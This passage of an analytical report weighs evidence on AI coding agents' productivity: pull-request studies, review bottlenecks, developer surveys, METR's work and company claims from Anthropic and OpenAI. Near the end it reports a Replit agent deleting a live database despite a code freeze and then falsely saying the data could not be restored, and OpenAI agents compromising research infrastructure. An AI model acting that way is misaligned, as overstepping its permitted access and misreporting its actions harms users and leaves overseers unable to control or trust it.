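Later research on pull requests gives a more favourable picture of quality. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which compares five autonomous agents with people in popular projects, found that agents' pull requests had security weaknesses no more often than people's and needed no more follow-up work per line. The differences between agents were larger than the difference between agents and people. The odds that a project later reversed a change were half as high for the best agent as for people, and 31% higher for the worst agent than for people.

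These results don't contradict those of He and colleagues. Popular projects review changes carefully, and developers may have given the agents small, well-defined tasks. Each pull request can also be acceptable by itself while the project as a whole becomes harder to understand. According to Woodruff, bug reports per developer at Jellyfish's customers did not change significantly after the firms adopted agents. That is reassuring, but in this measure a misplaced button counts the same as a failure that takes a service offline for a day.

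### Whether issues and releases are fair measures of output

The case that agents add much more code than finished software depends on measuring finished software properly. Resolved issues are a useful measure because a team normally closes an issue only when the work is in use, and an agent cannot inflate the count by writing longer code. But issues vary in size, so the count would understate the progress of teams with agents if they took on bigger issues. To check for this, Chen and Stratton trained software to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

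That check covers only work that teams record. A developer who asks an agent to fix a small annoyance in five minutes may never create an issue for it. Teams also tend to plan a certain number of issues for each period, and may be slow to raise that number. Both would make the effect of agents look too small.

Releases are a worse measure because many projects publish on a fixed schedule, however much has changed. *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory* (Cate, 2026) describes a system of agents that produces about two pull requests an hour, which go out in a daily release of around 50, so doubling its output would not change the number of releases. Online services often update continuously without publishing releases. Release counts can also overstate improvement, since a developer can use an agent to publish many trivial updates. Demirer and colleagues partly recognise the problem,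 since the final output in their theoretical model is the quality of the released software, which they could not observe directly.

Counts of code are also imperfect measures, since agents write wordy code and may make it easier to split the same work into more commits. Demirer and colleagues found no fall in the average number of lines per commit, so splitting does not seem to explain the increase in commits. Wordiness probably explains some of the difference between the 741% increase in lines and the 109% increase in commits. It explains less convincingly why releases increased less than commits.

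Resolved issues in companies and releases on GitHub are flawed measures in different ways, yet both rose much less than the amount of code. This makes the broad finding that gains shrink before they reach users more reliable than any particular ratio. For example, a 20% rise in releases does not mean that users received only 20% more useful software.

### Whether the review bottleneck will last

Companies have already begun to move people from writing code to reviewing it. According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton estimate in the November version of their study that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% after firms adopted agents, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The weak-link calculations leave out this kind of adjustment, though it had not been enough to stop approval times from rising.

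Review is hard to expand quickly because it depends on knowing the code. In the same data, 82.8% of reviews came from people who were already familiar with the code. Woodruff argues that a firm cannot solve the problem just by hiring, since new reviewers need time to learn the system. Agents could make this worse, because developers who write less of the code may understand less of it.

Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted automatic review, people still did most of the reviewing. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers. In the survey, 45% of respondents named review as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and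 benefits if companies worry about review.

Other evidence suggests that companies can reduce the bottleneck by changing how they work. Cate reports that output in November 2026 was on course to be about double that of September or October after changes to how work was managed, though this is one person's account of one project. The changes included finishing stalled work before starting more and having a person review the plan for each large feature before agents split it into pieces. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its models, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, since it implies that disappointing results may be the fault of the customer's organisation rather than the product.

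Better agents could also help by producing changes that need fewer corrections. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow if new tools keep taking on later stages of the work. The apparent rise in resolved issues between the two versions of Chen and Stratton's study is consistent with this, but one borderline estimate from a changed sample does not establish a trend.

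Woodruff describes two scenarios from the November version. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These figures come from a theoretical model, and five-year projections about AI deserve little confidence, but the gap between them shows why companies will want faster reviews.

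Faster reviews are not always better. Chen and Stratton's model implies that the quality of code arriving for review has fallen, yet bug reports have not risen, probably because reviewers catch the mistakes and send the work back. Some of the delay therefore comes from keeping bad code away from users. Woodruff warns that approval times would fall whether reviewers understood changes more quickly or stopped reading them. To tell which had happened, a company would have to track serious failures and reversed changes for months after approval. Chen and Stratton had no data on serious failures.

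## Surveys of who uses agents and what they gain

Company records such as those from Jellyfish track code, reviews and resolved issues, but they miss any work that nobody logs. Surveys can cover that work, as well as jobs outside programming. Their answers are more reliable about whether people use agents than about how much they gain. A developer can usually remember whether they used an agent last week, but to estimate the gain they have to imagine the same week without one.

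### How many developers use agents

In 2025, 31% of respondents to the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, used AI agents at work. The share was 59% when the company asked 1,100 people the same question in late April 2026 (*Agents on a leash*, 2026). Most of the growth was in daily use, which rose from 14% to 37%.

More people use some kind of AI tool than use agents. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 58% of respondents used an AI tool daily in early 2026, up from 47% in 2025. If the two samples are comparable, about a third of the people who used AI every day did not use an agent every day.

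The next annual survey drew more than 30,000 responses. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of AI users used coding agents and 63% used chatbots. Of those with a coding assistant or agent, 73% used it daily, which would be about 48% of all AI users.

JetBrains, which sells programming tools, reports much higher figures. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and puts weekly use of coding agents at work at 90% and daily use at 68%. The company set quotas for each region and weighted the answers by employment status, programming language, familiarity with its own products and other factors. This makes the sample more like the world's developers in those respects, but it can't correct for AI enthusiasts being more willing to fill in the questionnaire.

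Agent use was much lower in an earlier survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software teams. TechRepublic's *Google DORA Research* reports that 61% of the nearly 5,000 technology professionals surveyed in June and July 2025 had "never" used AI in agent mode.

| Survey | Date | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, annual | 2025 | AI agents at work, at any frequency | 31% |
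| DORA | June–July 2025 | Agent mode, at least occasionally | 39% |
| Stack Overflow, short survey | April 2026 | AI agents at work, at any frequency | 59% |
| JetBrains | May–July 2026 | Coding agents at work, at least weekly | 90% |
| Stack Overflow, annual | 2026 | Coding agents, among AI users only | 66% |

Part of the gap between 59% and 90% comes from who answered. JetBrains counted only people who write code in jobs such as software engineer or data scientist, whereas Stack Overflow's April sample also included students, academics and executives. But even among the full-stack developers in that sample (those who work on both the parts of a program that users see and the parts they don't), only 59% used agents. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions and in the two companies' audiences.

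### How the wording changes the answer

Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) states that 95% of respondents to DORA's 2025 survey rely on AI. *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) puts adoption among the same respondents at 90%. Only 39% had ever used agent mode.

According to DORA's *Survey Questions*, one question was whether people used AI tools as part of their work, which probably produced the 90% figure. Another was how much they had relied on AI in the last three months. 5% answered "not at all", so the 95% figure includes the 30% who answered "a little".

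The survey defined agent use narrowly, as "AI autonomously operating in the background, possibly making changes without direct oversight." A developer who watched Claude Code fix auth.ts and approved each edit would not fit that definition, and would probably have chosen "collaborative", DORA's term for using AI to make broad, coordinated changes to code. The 61% had therefore never used an autonomous agent, but some of them may have used interactive agents every day. The figure is also old, since the survey took place months before the models of November 2025. DORA's Nathen Harvey suggested in Jellyfish's *AI as Amplifier* that it had probably already fallen.

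Stack Overflow's April question may also have undercounted agent users. People who didn't use agents could answer that they used other AI technology "that is not autonomous", and someone whose agent asks permission at every step might well have picked that answer. The company's later annual survey used a looser category. Its summary refers to both "coding agents" and "AI coding assistants/agents", so the 66% may include people who only use autocomplete.

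Changes in wording also make comparisons between years risky. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that until 2025 Stack Overflow asked about AI tools "in your development process", but in 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work". A developer who uses a chatbot only to write emails could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Stack Overflow also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so Our World in Data had to define professionals differently for 2026.

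Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that the share of respondents with some level of trust in AI's output rose from 31% to more than 87% in a year. But the 87% includes 48% who trust AI when they can easily check the output and 16% who trust it only for low-risk work, and a sceptic could choose either of those answers. Only 7% trust AI for many tasks including important decisions.

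Despite these problems, the surveys consistently show that most developers who answer such questionnaires were using agents by mid-2026, and that many used them every day. They don't support a more exact figure for developers in general.

### How much freedom people give their agents

Most users kept their agents under supervision. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run without oversight, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval. About 69% worked with a single agent, and 54% of that group used it daily, compared with 85% of people with multiple specialised agents.

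Developers also mostly kept agents away from the riskiest work. In the 2026 annual survey, 67% of those who used AI for development had it write code in areas they knew well, and 61% used it for debugging. Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake can affect customers immediately. These answers fit the usage logs, which show developers watching their agents and often correcting them.

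Worries about agents had eased somewhat. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that accuracy was a concern fell from 57% to 47% in a year, and the share who strongly agreed that security was a concern fell from 56% to 44%. The annual and April samples differ, so part of the change may be due to who answered.

### Agents outside programming

There is much less survey data on agents in other kinds of work. Stack Overflow's April question covered work of any kind, "development or otherwise". Daily use was 55% in financial technology, 50% in media and advertising, 44% in software development, 36% in healthcare and 17% in energy.

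The respondents came through a site for programmers, so those from healthcare were probably writing software for hospitals rather than treating patients. This makes the figures weak evidence that agents have spread far beyond code. The groups were also small. If the 1,100 respondents were spread evenly over the 13 industries listed, each group would have about 85 people, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points even in a random sample.

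Notion (2026) surveyed businesses and found that 90% of teams that used agents let them change data as well as read it, up from 52% a year earlier. In the latest survey, 65% said their agents could make changes with a person involved, 25% gave them full autonomy and 10% limited them to reading. Notion sells office software with agents built in, and ran the survey with the investment firm Amplify and the web-hosting company Vercel, which also sells tools for building agents.

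Teams' most common safeguards were having a person approve the agent's actions and denying it access to certain tools and data. Notion calls these methods fairly primitive and suggests that agents have so little freedom partly because nobody is sure how to manage them.

"Full autonomy" here describes what an agent is allowed to do, not how much it can do successfully. An agent that reads a customer's message and updates one field in a database without approval would count as fully autonomous, even though the job takes only two steps. The percentages also exclude teams that tried agents and gave up.

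People also use agents outside programming, mostly with a person approving what the agents do. But the evidence doesn't establish that any other use is comparable to coding, which accounted for nearly half of the agent activity in Anthropic's logs. No other field exceeded a few per cent.

### What METR's respondents gained

Most surveys ask whether AI makes people more productive without defining productivity. DORA, for instance, offered seven answers from "extremely decreased" to "extremely increased", and more than 80% of respondents reported an increase. That figure counts small and large increases equally.

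Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, asking for numerical answers. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but using coding agents for only seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

One question was how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. The median answer was three times as long, so the median respondent believed AI cut the time by 67%.

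METR also asked about value, which it defined as what the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. It put this question in three ways:

- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have delivered without AI?

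Someone who thought AI had doubled the value of their work should answer "two months" to the first version of the question, "about two copies" to the second and "one half" to the third. The median gain ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across these versions, which were meant to be nearly equivalent. The range reflects the change in wording and is not a margin of error. METR had expected the first and third versions to give roughly equal results and was surprised that they differed.

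For one of the three versions, METR also asked about other years. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. The 2025 figure, recalled a year later, is especially suspect because in METR's own trial from early 2025, developers who believed AI was saving them time were slower with it.

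### Why speed overstates value

As in the transcripts of METR's own staff, people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and these tasks raise the gain in speed more than the gain in value.

METR illustrates this with an academic who uses AI to make a small website. Suppose the academic works 40 hours a week and spends four of them on the website, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand. AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours. Without AI, the week's work would have taken

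36 + (4 × 30) = 156 hours,

or 3.9 times as long. The academic can truthfully report that the week's work took 74% less time with AI.

But without AI, the academic would never have spent three weeks building a website. They would have used those four hours for research. If the website is worth twice as much as four hours of research (a figure chosen only for illustration), the value of the week rises from 40 units to

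36 + (4 × 2) = 44 units.

That is an increase of 10%. If the website is worth less than the research it replaced, the week's work is worth less than it would have been without AI, even though the week appears almost four times as productive.

The speed gain depends on which tasks the academic has in mind. AI saves no time on the 40 hours of research they would have done without AI, but it cuts the time needed for the work they actually did by 74%. METR suspects that people who answer such questions usually think of the work they actually did.

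Survey answers about hours saved can also understate AI's value. They miss most of the benefit when AI lets someone do a far more valuable task than they could have managed before, such as a data analysis that changes the direction of a project.

METR had expected a larger gap between the two measures because it thought many respondents would have taken on projects like the website. Fewer may have done so than it assumed. Or some people may have answered the value questions by thinking about time, which METR believes is common. In that case, even the value figures are too high.

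### Reasons to doubt the size of the gains

About 2% of the people METR emailed completed the survey. Response rates were much higher among its own staff and their professional contacts. People who finish a long questionnaire about AI may have thought about it more than most people or hold unusual views on it. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each, which probably brought in some people with less interest in AI but can't make up for the 98% who didn't complete the survey.

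Many respondents also had trouble with the questions. METR checked for contradictory or impossible answers and removed 10 of the original 359 people for giving too many. Only about a third of respondents gave none. The most common problem was shares of working time that added up to at least 150%. Most results did not depend on how strict METR was about removing people, but the median speed gain could change.

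METR then looked closely at the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions.

| What METR concluded | People |
|---|---|
| Public work showed that the gain was overstated | 2 |
| The person's description of what agents could do seemed doubtful | 2 |
| Agents were doing a lot of useful work, but the gain was probably in quantity rather than value | 1 |
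| Not enough information to judge | 2 |

METR could not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of the seven extreme cases. A few researchers did the review informally, and these cases are weak evidence about the people who answered 1.5 or 2. But the review is useful because it compared answers with actual work, and the answers were wrong in both cases where METR could see that work.

METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, so they may have corrected for the tendency to overestimate, or overcorrected for it. Alternatively, their work may suit AI less well or offer fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps a lot. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean that the other groups overestimated their gains.

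When METR asked respondents how much of their salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, the median answer was 29%. METR considers this weak evidence that they value AI highly, since nobody had to pay and some people named more than their entire estimated salary. Employees are also poorly placed to judge the tools' value, because most of the value of their extra work goes to their employer.

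### What organisations report

In the August 2026 McKinsey study that Ververs and colleagues cite, 25% of organisations reported that productivity had at least doubled and 30% reported that it had fallen, which leaves 45% with smaller gains or no change.

These percentages are hard to compare with METR's because they count organisations instead of people. A developer who doubles their own output may add much less to the company's output if colleagues can't review the extra code fast enough. Ververs and colleagues also don't say how McKinsey defined productivity. "Twice as productive" could mean twice as many finished features, twice as much code or a manager's general impression. The comparisons of companies before and after adoption found very different results for code and for finished work.

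The organisations with the largest improvements most often named redesigned workflows as a main cause, and this usually involved changing developers' roles. McKinsey sells advice on reorganising companies around AI, so it benefits from this finding. It also benefits from the finding that 30% had losses, since companies doing badly with AI are likely clients. The results could still be correct, but an independent study would be stronger evidence.

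Two vendors' surveys suggest that individual gains don't easily become company gains. GitLab sells software for managing all of development, including testing and review. In its survey, 78% of respondents said they wrote code faster, but overall delivery had not sped up because testing and review had become bottlenecks, according to InfoQ's *AI Tools Accelerates Coding, But Not Overall Software Delivery, GitLab Research Finds* (2026). Chen and Stratton's records from several hundred firms are better evidence for the same pattern because they don't depend on people's impressions.

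Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira, surveyed developers in 2025 and 2026. The share who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI.

The two figures are probably not both accurate, because together they imply that AI became much less helpful during a year in which the models improved and agent use roughly doubled. Enthusiasm may have inflated the 2025 figure, since ten hours is a quarter of a normal working week and METR's trial that year found no saving. By 2026, developers may have forgotten how long things used to take and so underestimated their savings. Some of the fall could be real, if people now spend the hours they saved on checking what agents produce. Engineering leaders in the survey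 reported spending even more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. A change in who answered the survey may also have contributed to the fall.

### How far self-reports can be corrected

Surveys are a good way to learn which tools people use and for what, how they supervise those tools, and what worries they have. They are cheap and can cover thousands of workplaces that would never share their records. On these subjects, the main dangers are loose wording and unrepresentative samples, and readers can spot both by reading the questions and the method.

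Errors in reported gains are harder to fix. METR notes that surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments have, but most of the experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later, so better tools could explain part of the difference. METR knows of only one study that compared people's estimates with measured times for the same work, its own trial from early 2025.

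That trial doesn't provide a reliable way to correct the 67% reduction in time reported in METR's 2026 survey. The developers in the trial thought AI had cut their time by 20% when it had raised it by 19%, an error of 39 percentage points. Subtracting 39 points from 67% leaves a reduction of 28%. Alternatively, the trial's tasks took about 1.5 times as long as the developers believed (1.19 ÷ 0.80), and multiplying the remaining 33% of the time in the survey by 1.5 gives a reduction of about 50%. The data give no reason to prefer either method, and both assume that a varied group using agents in 2026 misjudged its speed in the same way as 16 open-source developers did a year earlier.

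Checking whether people's answers agree with each other doesn't solve the problem either. It can catch carelessness, but if everyone overestimates AI by a similar amount, their answers will be consistent and still too high.

METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge an employee's output more soberly than the employee does. It would also like to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts with what they later report. Another idea is to take away some respondents' AI tools for a month, instead of only asking about giving them up. That would show what people are willing to pay to keep the tools, though it would face the same reluctance that disrupted METR's second trial.

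## Company claims, outside checks and reported failures

Survey respondents may misjudge what agents do for them, but unlike the companies that make agents, most have nothing to sell. These companies do, however, hold detailed records of their own staff's work that outsiders rarely see. Most of the figures they publish measure activity, such as code written or hours agents ran, so readers have to work out what that activity produced.

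### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. In an amended version, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from 金融界. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average.

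Companies face legal penalties for false statements in such filings, so the figure is more credible than a remark in an interview. But the company still has to decide what counts as a contribution and when Claude counts as its author, for example when Claude writes 100 lines and an engineer rewrites 20 of them before the merge. The headline of a French trade-press article on the original filing, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), refers to the code of Claude itself, which may be only part of what Anthropic's engineers write.

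AI's share of code can also rise without people writing any less. Suppose an engineer who writes 100 lines a day by hand starts using an agent that adds 900 lines a day of tests and throwaway scripts. AI now writes 90% of the code, though the engineer still writes 100 lines a day. The share doesn't measure the work of deciding what to build and reviewing the result.

The 45-fold increase is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Unless 2024 was an unusually slow year, either output per person rose more than fivefold in one quarter or the two figures count different things.

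METR researcher Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to estimate what the eightfold increase implied for research. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output if new code was as good and as concise as code from before 2025. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

A simple example shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose research output is proportional to

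code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3).

Output then doubles when the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same. If agents take twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and output rises by 59%. The weak-link model that Demirer and colleagues use would give a smaller gain.

Anthropic's figure is much lower. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by how long they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic writes separately that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement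 about which goals to pursue.

### Hours saved and productivity multiples

Claims about hours saved depend on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, and METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge this. A further problem with claims that AI makes staff several times as productive is that they seem to cover the whole job.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold productivity gain at the company is very unlikely. On a straightforward reading, such a gain means Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if every technical employee could instead work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Even if AI did all of an employee's coding instantly, coding would have to take up three-quarters of the job for the employee to become four times as productive.

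Companies' staff surveys can have basic flaws. In a May review of an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, METR (2026) said the company's survey of how its staff used its models had a small sample, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence and thought the survey showed little either way.

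OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the most advanced agents. The median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that implies six people with agents produce as much as ten without, or 67% more per person. But the question was hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that makes agents.

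### Tokens and running time

Vendors charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of tokens a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). By October the median had reached $2,400. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports spending of up to $23,000 a day.

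These amounts are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the company's own costs are presumably lower. Because they measure what goes into the work, the median's rise of about fourfold in two months does not show that researchers achieved four times as much.

Longer tasks use a disproportionate number of tokens because the agent loop sends the model the whole record of earlier steps each time. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 10-step task makes the model read

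1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens,

while a 20-step task makes it read 210,000. Vendors usually charge less for text that a model has just processed, so the bill rises less steeply. An agent that goes round in circles still uses more tokens than one that finds the answer at once. Employees with a target for token use could meet it by having an agent summarise the same files every morning.

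Running time has similar problems. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. The total can exceed 24 hours because researchers run several agents at once, and more than two-thirds of the researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four. A model that did the same work in half the time would halve the figure. An agent waiting for a test to finish may also count as running.

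Companies could replace all these figures with ones that outsiders could test.

| Claim | More informative figure |
|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of our code | Share of AI-written lines still in use six months later, with human edits counted separately |
| AI saves our staff ten hours a week | Difference in total time, including review, on tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without AI |
| Our staff use $2,400 of tokens a day | Total cost per accepted change, compared with similar changes before agents |
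| Our agents run for 46 hours a day per researcher | Share of delegated tasks accepted, and how often people had to step in |

### OpenAI's success rates on its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) covers the tasks that its researchers delegate to agents. According to The Rundown AI, in October agents completed, without anyone stepping in, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

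Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved model-serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen calls this a 75% failure rate, but if the 25% counts only unaided successes, as the overall rate does, agents may have completed some of the remaining tasks with human help.

OpenAI said it judged success in its September report with an "agentic classifier", an AI system that examines each case. The classifier decided whether the agent had succeeded and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI counted only tasks whose actual outcome it could determine.

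If the November figures come from the same method, the excluded tasks could change the success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks and the outcome is clear for 50, of which agents complete 23. The reported success rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 73%, depending on what happened to the other 50. The exclusions probably make the rate look too high, because a task that ends with passing tests is probably easier to classify than an open-ended investigation, and agents tend to do better at tasks that end with passing tests.

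The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. For example, if they delegated only monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing code for serving models (25%), increasing the share of monitoring tasks from 10% to 40% would raise overall success from 30% to 47% without agents improving at either. Better models probably account for some of the actual increase, but OpenAI's figures don't show how much.

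Unaided success is the right measure for anyone who wants to leave an agent to work alone, but it understates what a supervised agent can do. In the six months before September, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A researcher who spends five minutes correcting an agent on such a task may save most of a day.

OpenAI's rates are far less impressive than GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of a working week. Even with full access to the company's best models, its researchers could not expect an agent to finish an average three-hour task unaided. These rates are some of the more credible company evidence because they come from real assignments and are not especially flattering. However, they depend on OpenAI's own classifier, and the tasks researchers delegate may not be typical of their work.

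Some less direct signs point to a real benefit. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of OpenAI's main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. Nobody had an obvious reason to exaggerate either change. Among researchers who ran experiments, the average number per person reached a record in August, although OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025. High-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of the tokens agents produced. In interviews for the November report, staff criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", but said that Codex had helped generate key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

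### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can examine records that a company won't publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

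METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the conclusion was limited to well-specified tasks.

The published estimate comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch's benchmark index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

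Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate of acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so an estimate based only on public models would have been too low. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

METR ran no controlled experiment, but its best guess was that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic without that assistance would still have been improving its models 1.18 times as fast as before (1 + 0.2 × 0.9). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the rest of the increase, but it thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

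Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose any such removal. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but readers cannot check whether the removed evidence supports the conclusion.

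Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. The public case therefore consists of an index of benchmark scores and the judgement of evaluators who saw more evidence. METR's independence counts in its favour, but it depends on AI companies for access, and several have given it free tokens.

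The investigation did find a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic added that its overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In this case the public wording made AI's effect seem smaller, perhaps because Anthropic was assessing the risks of automated research rather than advertising a product.

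In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's assessment is the strongest outside evidence that agents contribute to valuable work at one company, Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary software teams, because Anthropic's staff know the models unusually well and can use them before release, and many of their results are easy to score automatically.

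### Agent washing and false claims of automation

Some vendors sell products as agents that aren't agents. In June 2025, the research firm Gartner popularised the term "agent washing" for rebranding chatbots, assistants and older office-automation software as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling "agentic AI" were genuine.

Gartner's figure of 130 is an estimate, though people often repeat it as a count. The press release gave no list of companies and no test for telling a real agent from a fake one. It included a poll of 3,412 people who had attended a Gartner webinar, but the poll covered their organisations' investments in agents and could not show which products worked. Gartner also sells advice to companies choosing software, so it benefits from confusion about vendors. Some vendors certainly do sell fake agents, but the estimate is weak evidence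 of how common this was in 2025, let alone in late 2026.

Regulators have better evidence on particular companies because they can demand internal records. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the SEC found that the vast majority of orders needed human intervention.

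In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors brought cases against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. Saniger had raised more than $42 million for the app, which supposedly used AI to complete online purchases. According to prosecutors, contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere made the purchases by hand, and the app's automation rate was effectively zero.

Neither product was a coding agent, but the cases are useful because both claims were specific enough to test. Investigators could count orders and check how many a person had handled. If a vendor promises only "an AI teammate", no one can test the claim this way.

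### Two failures with real products

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which offers browser-based programming tools. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to make any changes, but it deleted the live database, along with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried and was able to restore it.

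Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This addressed the main weakness, because an agent cannot delete a database it has no access to. Previously, the only protection had been an instruction to the model, which an agent can ignore. Tang and colleagues found that developers objected to agents' work most often because the agents had not followed instructions. The false statement about the backup was a separate failure, and a less experienced user might have believed it and given up the data.

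A more serious incident took place a year later at OpenAI, where experts were using some of the best models available. In July 2026, the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, according to its September report, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that provides isolated computer environments for training, then restored it with many more restrictions.

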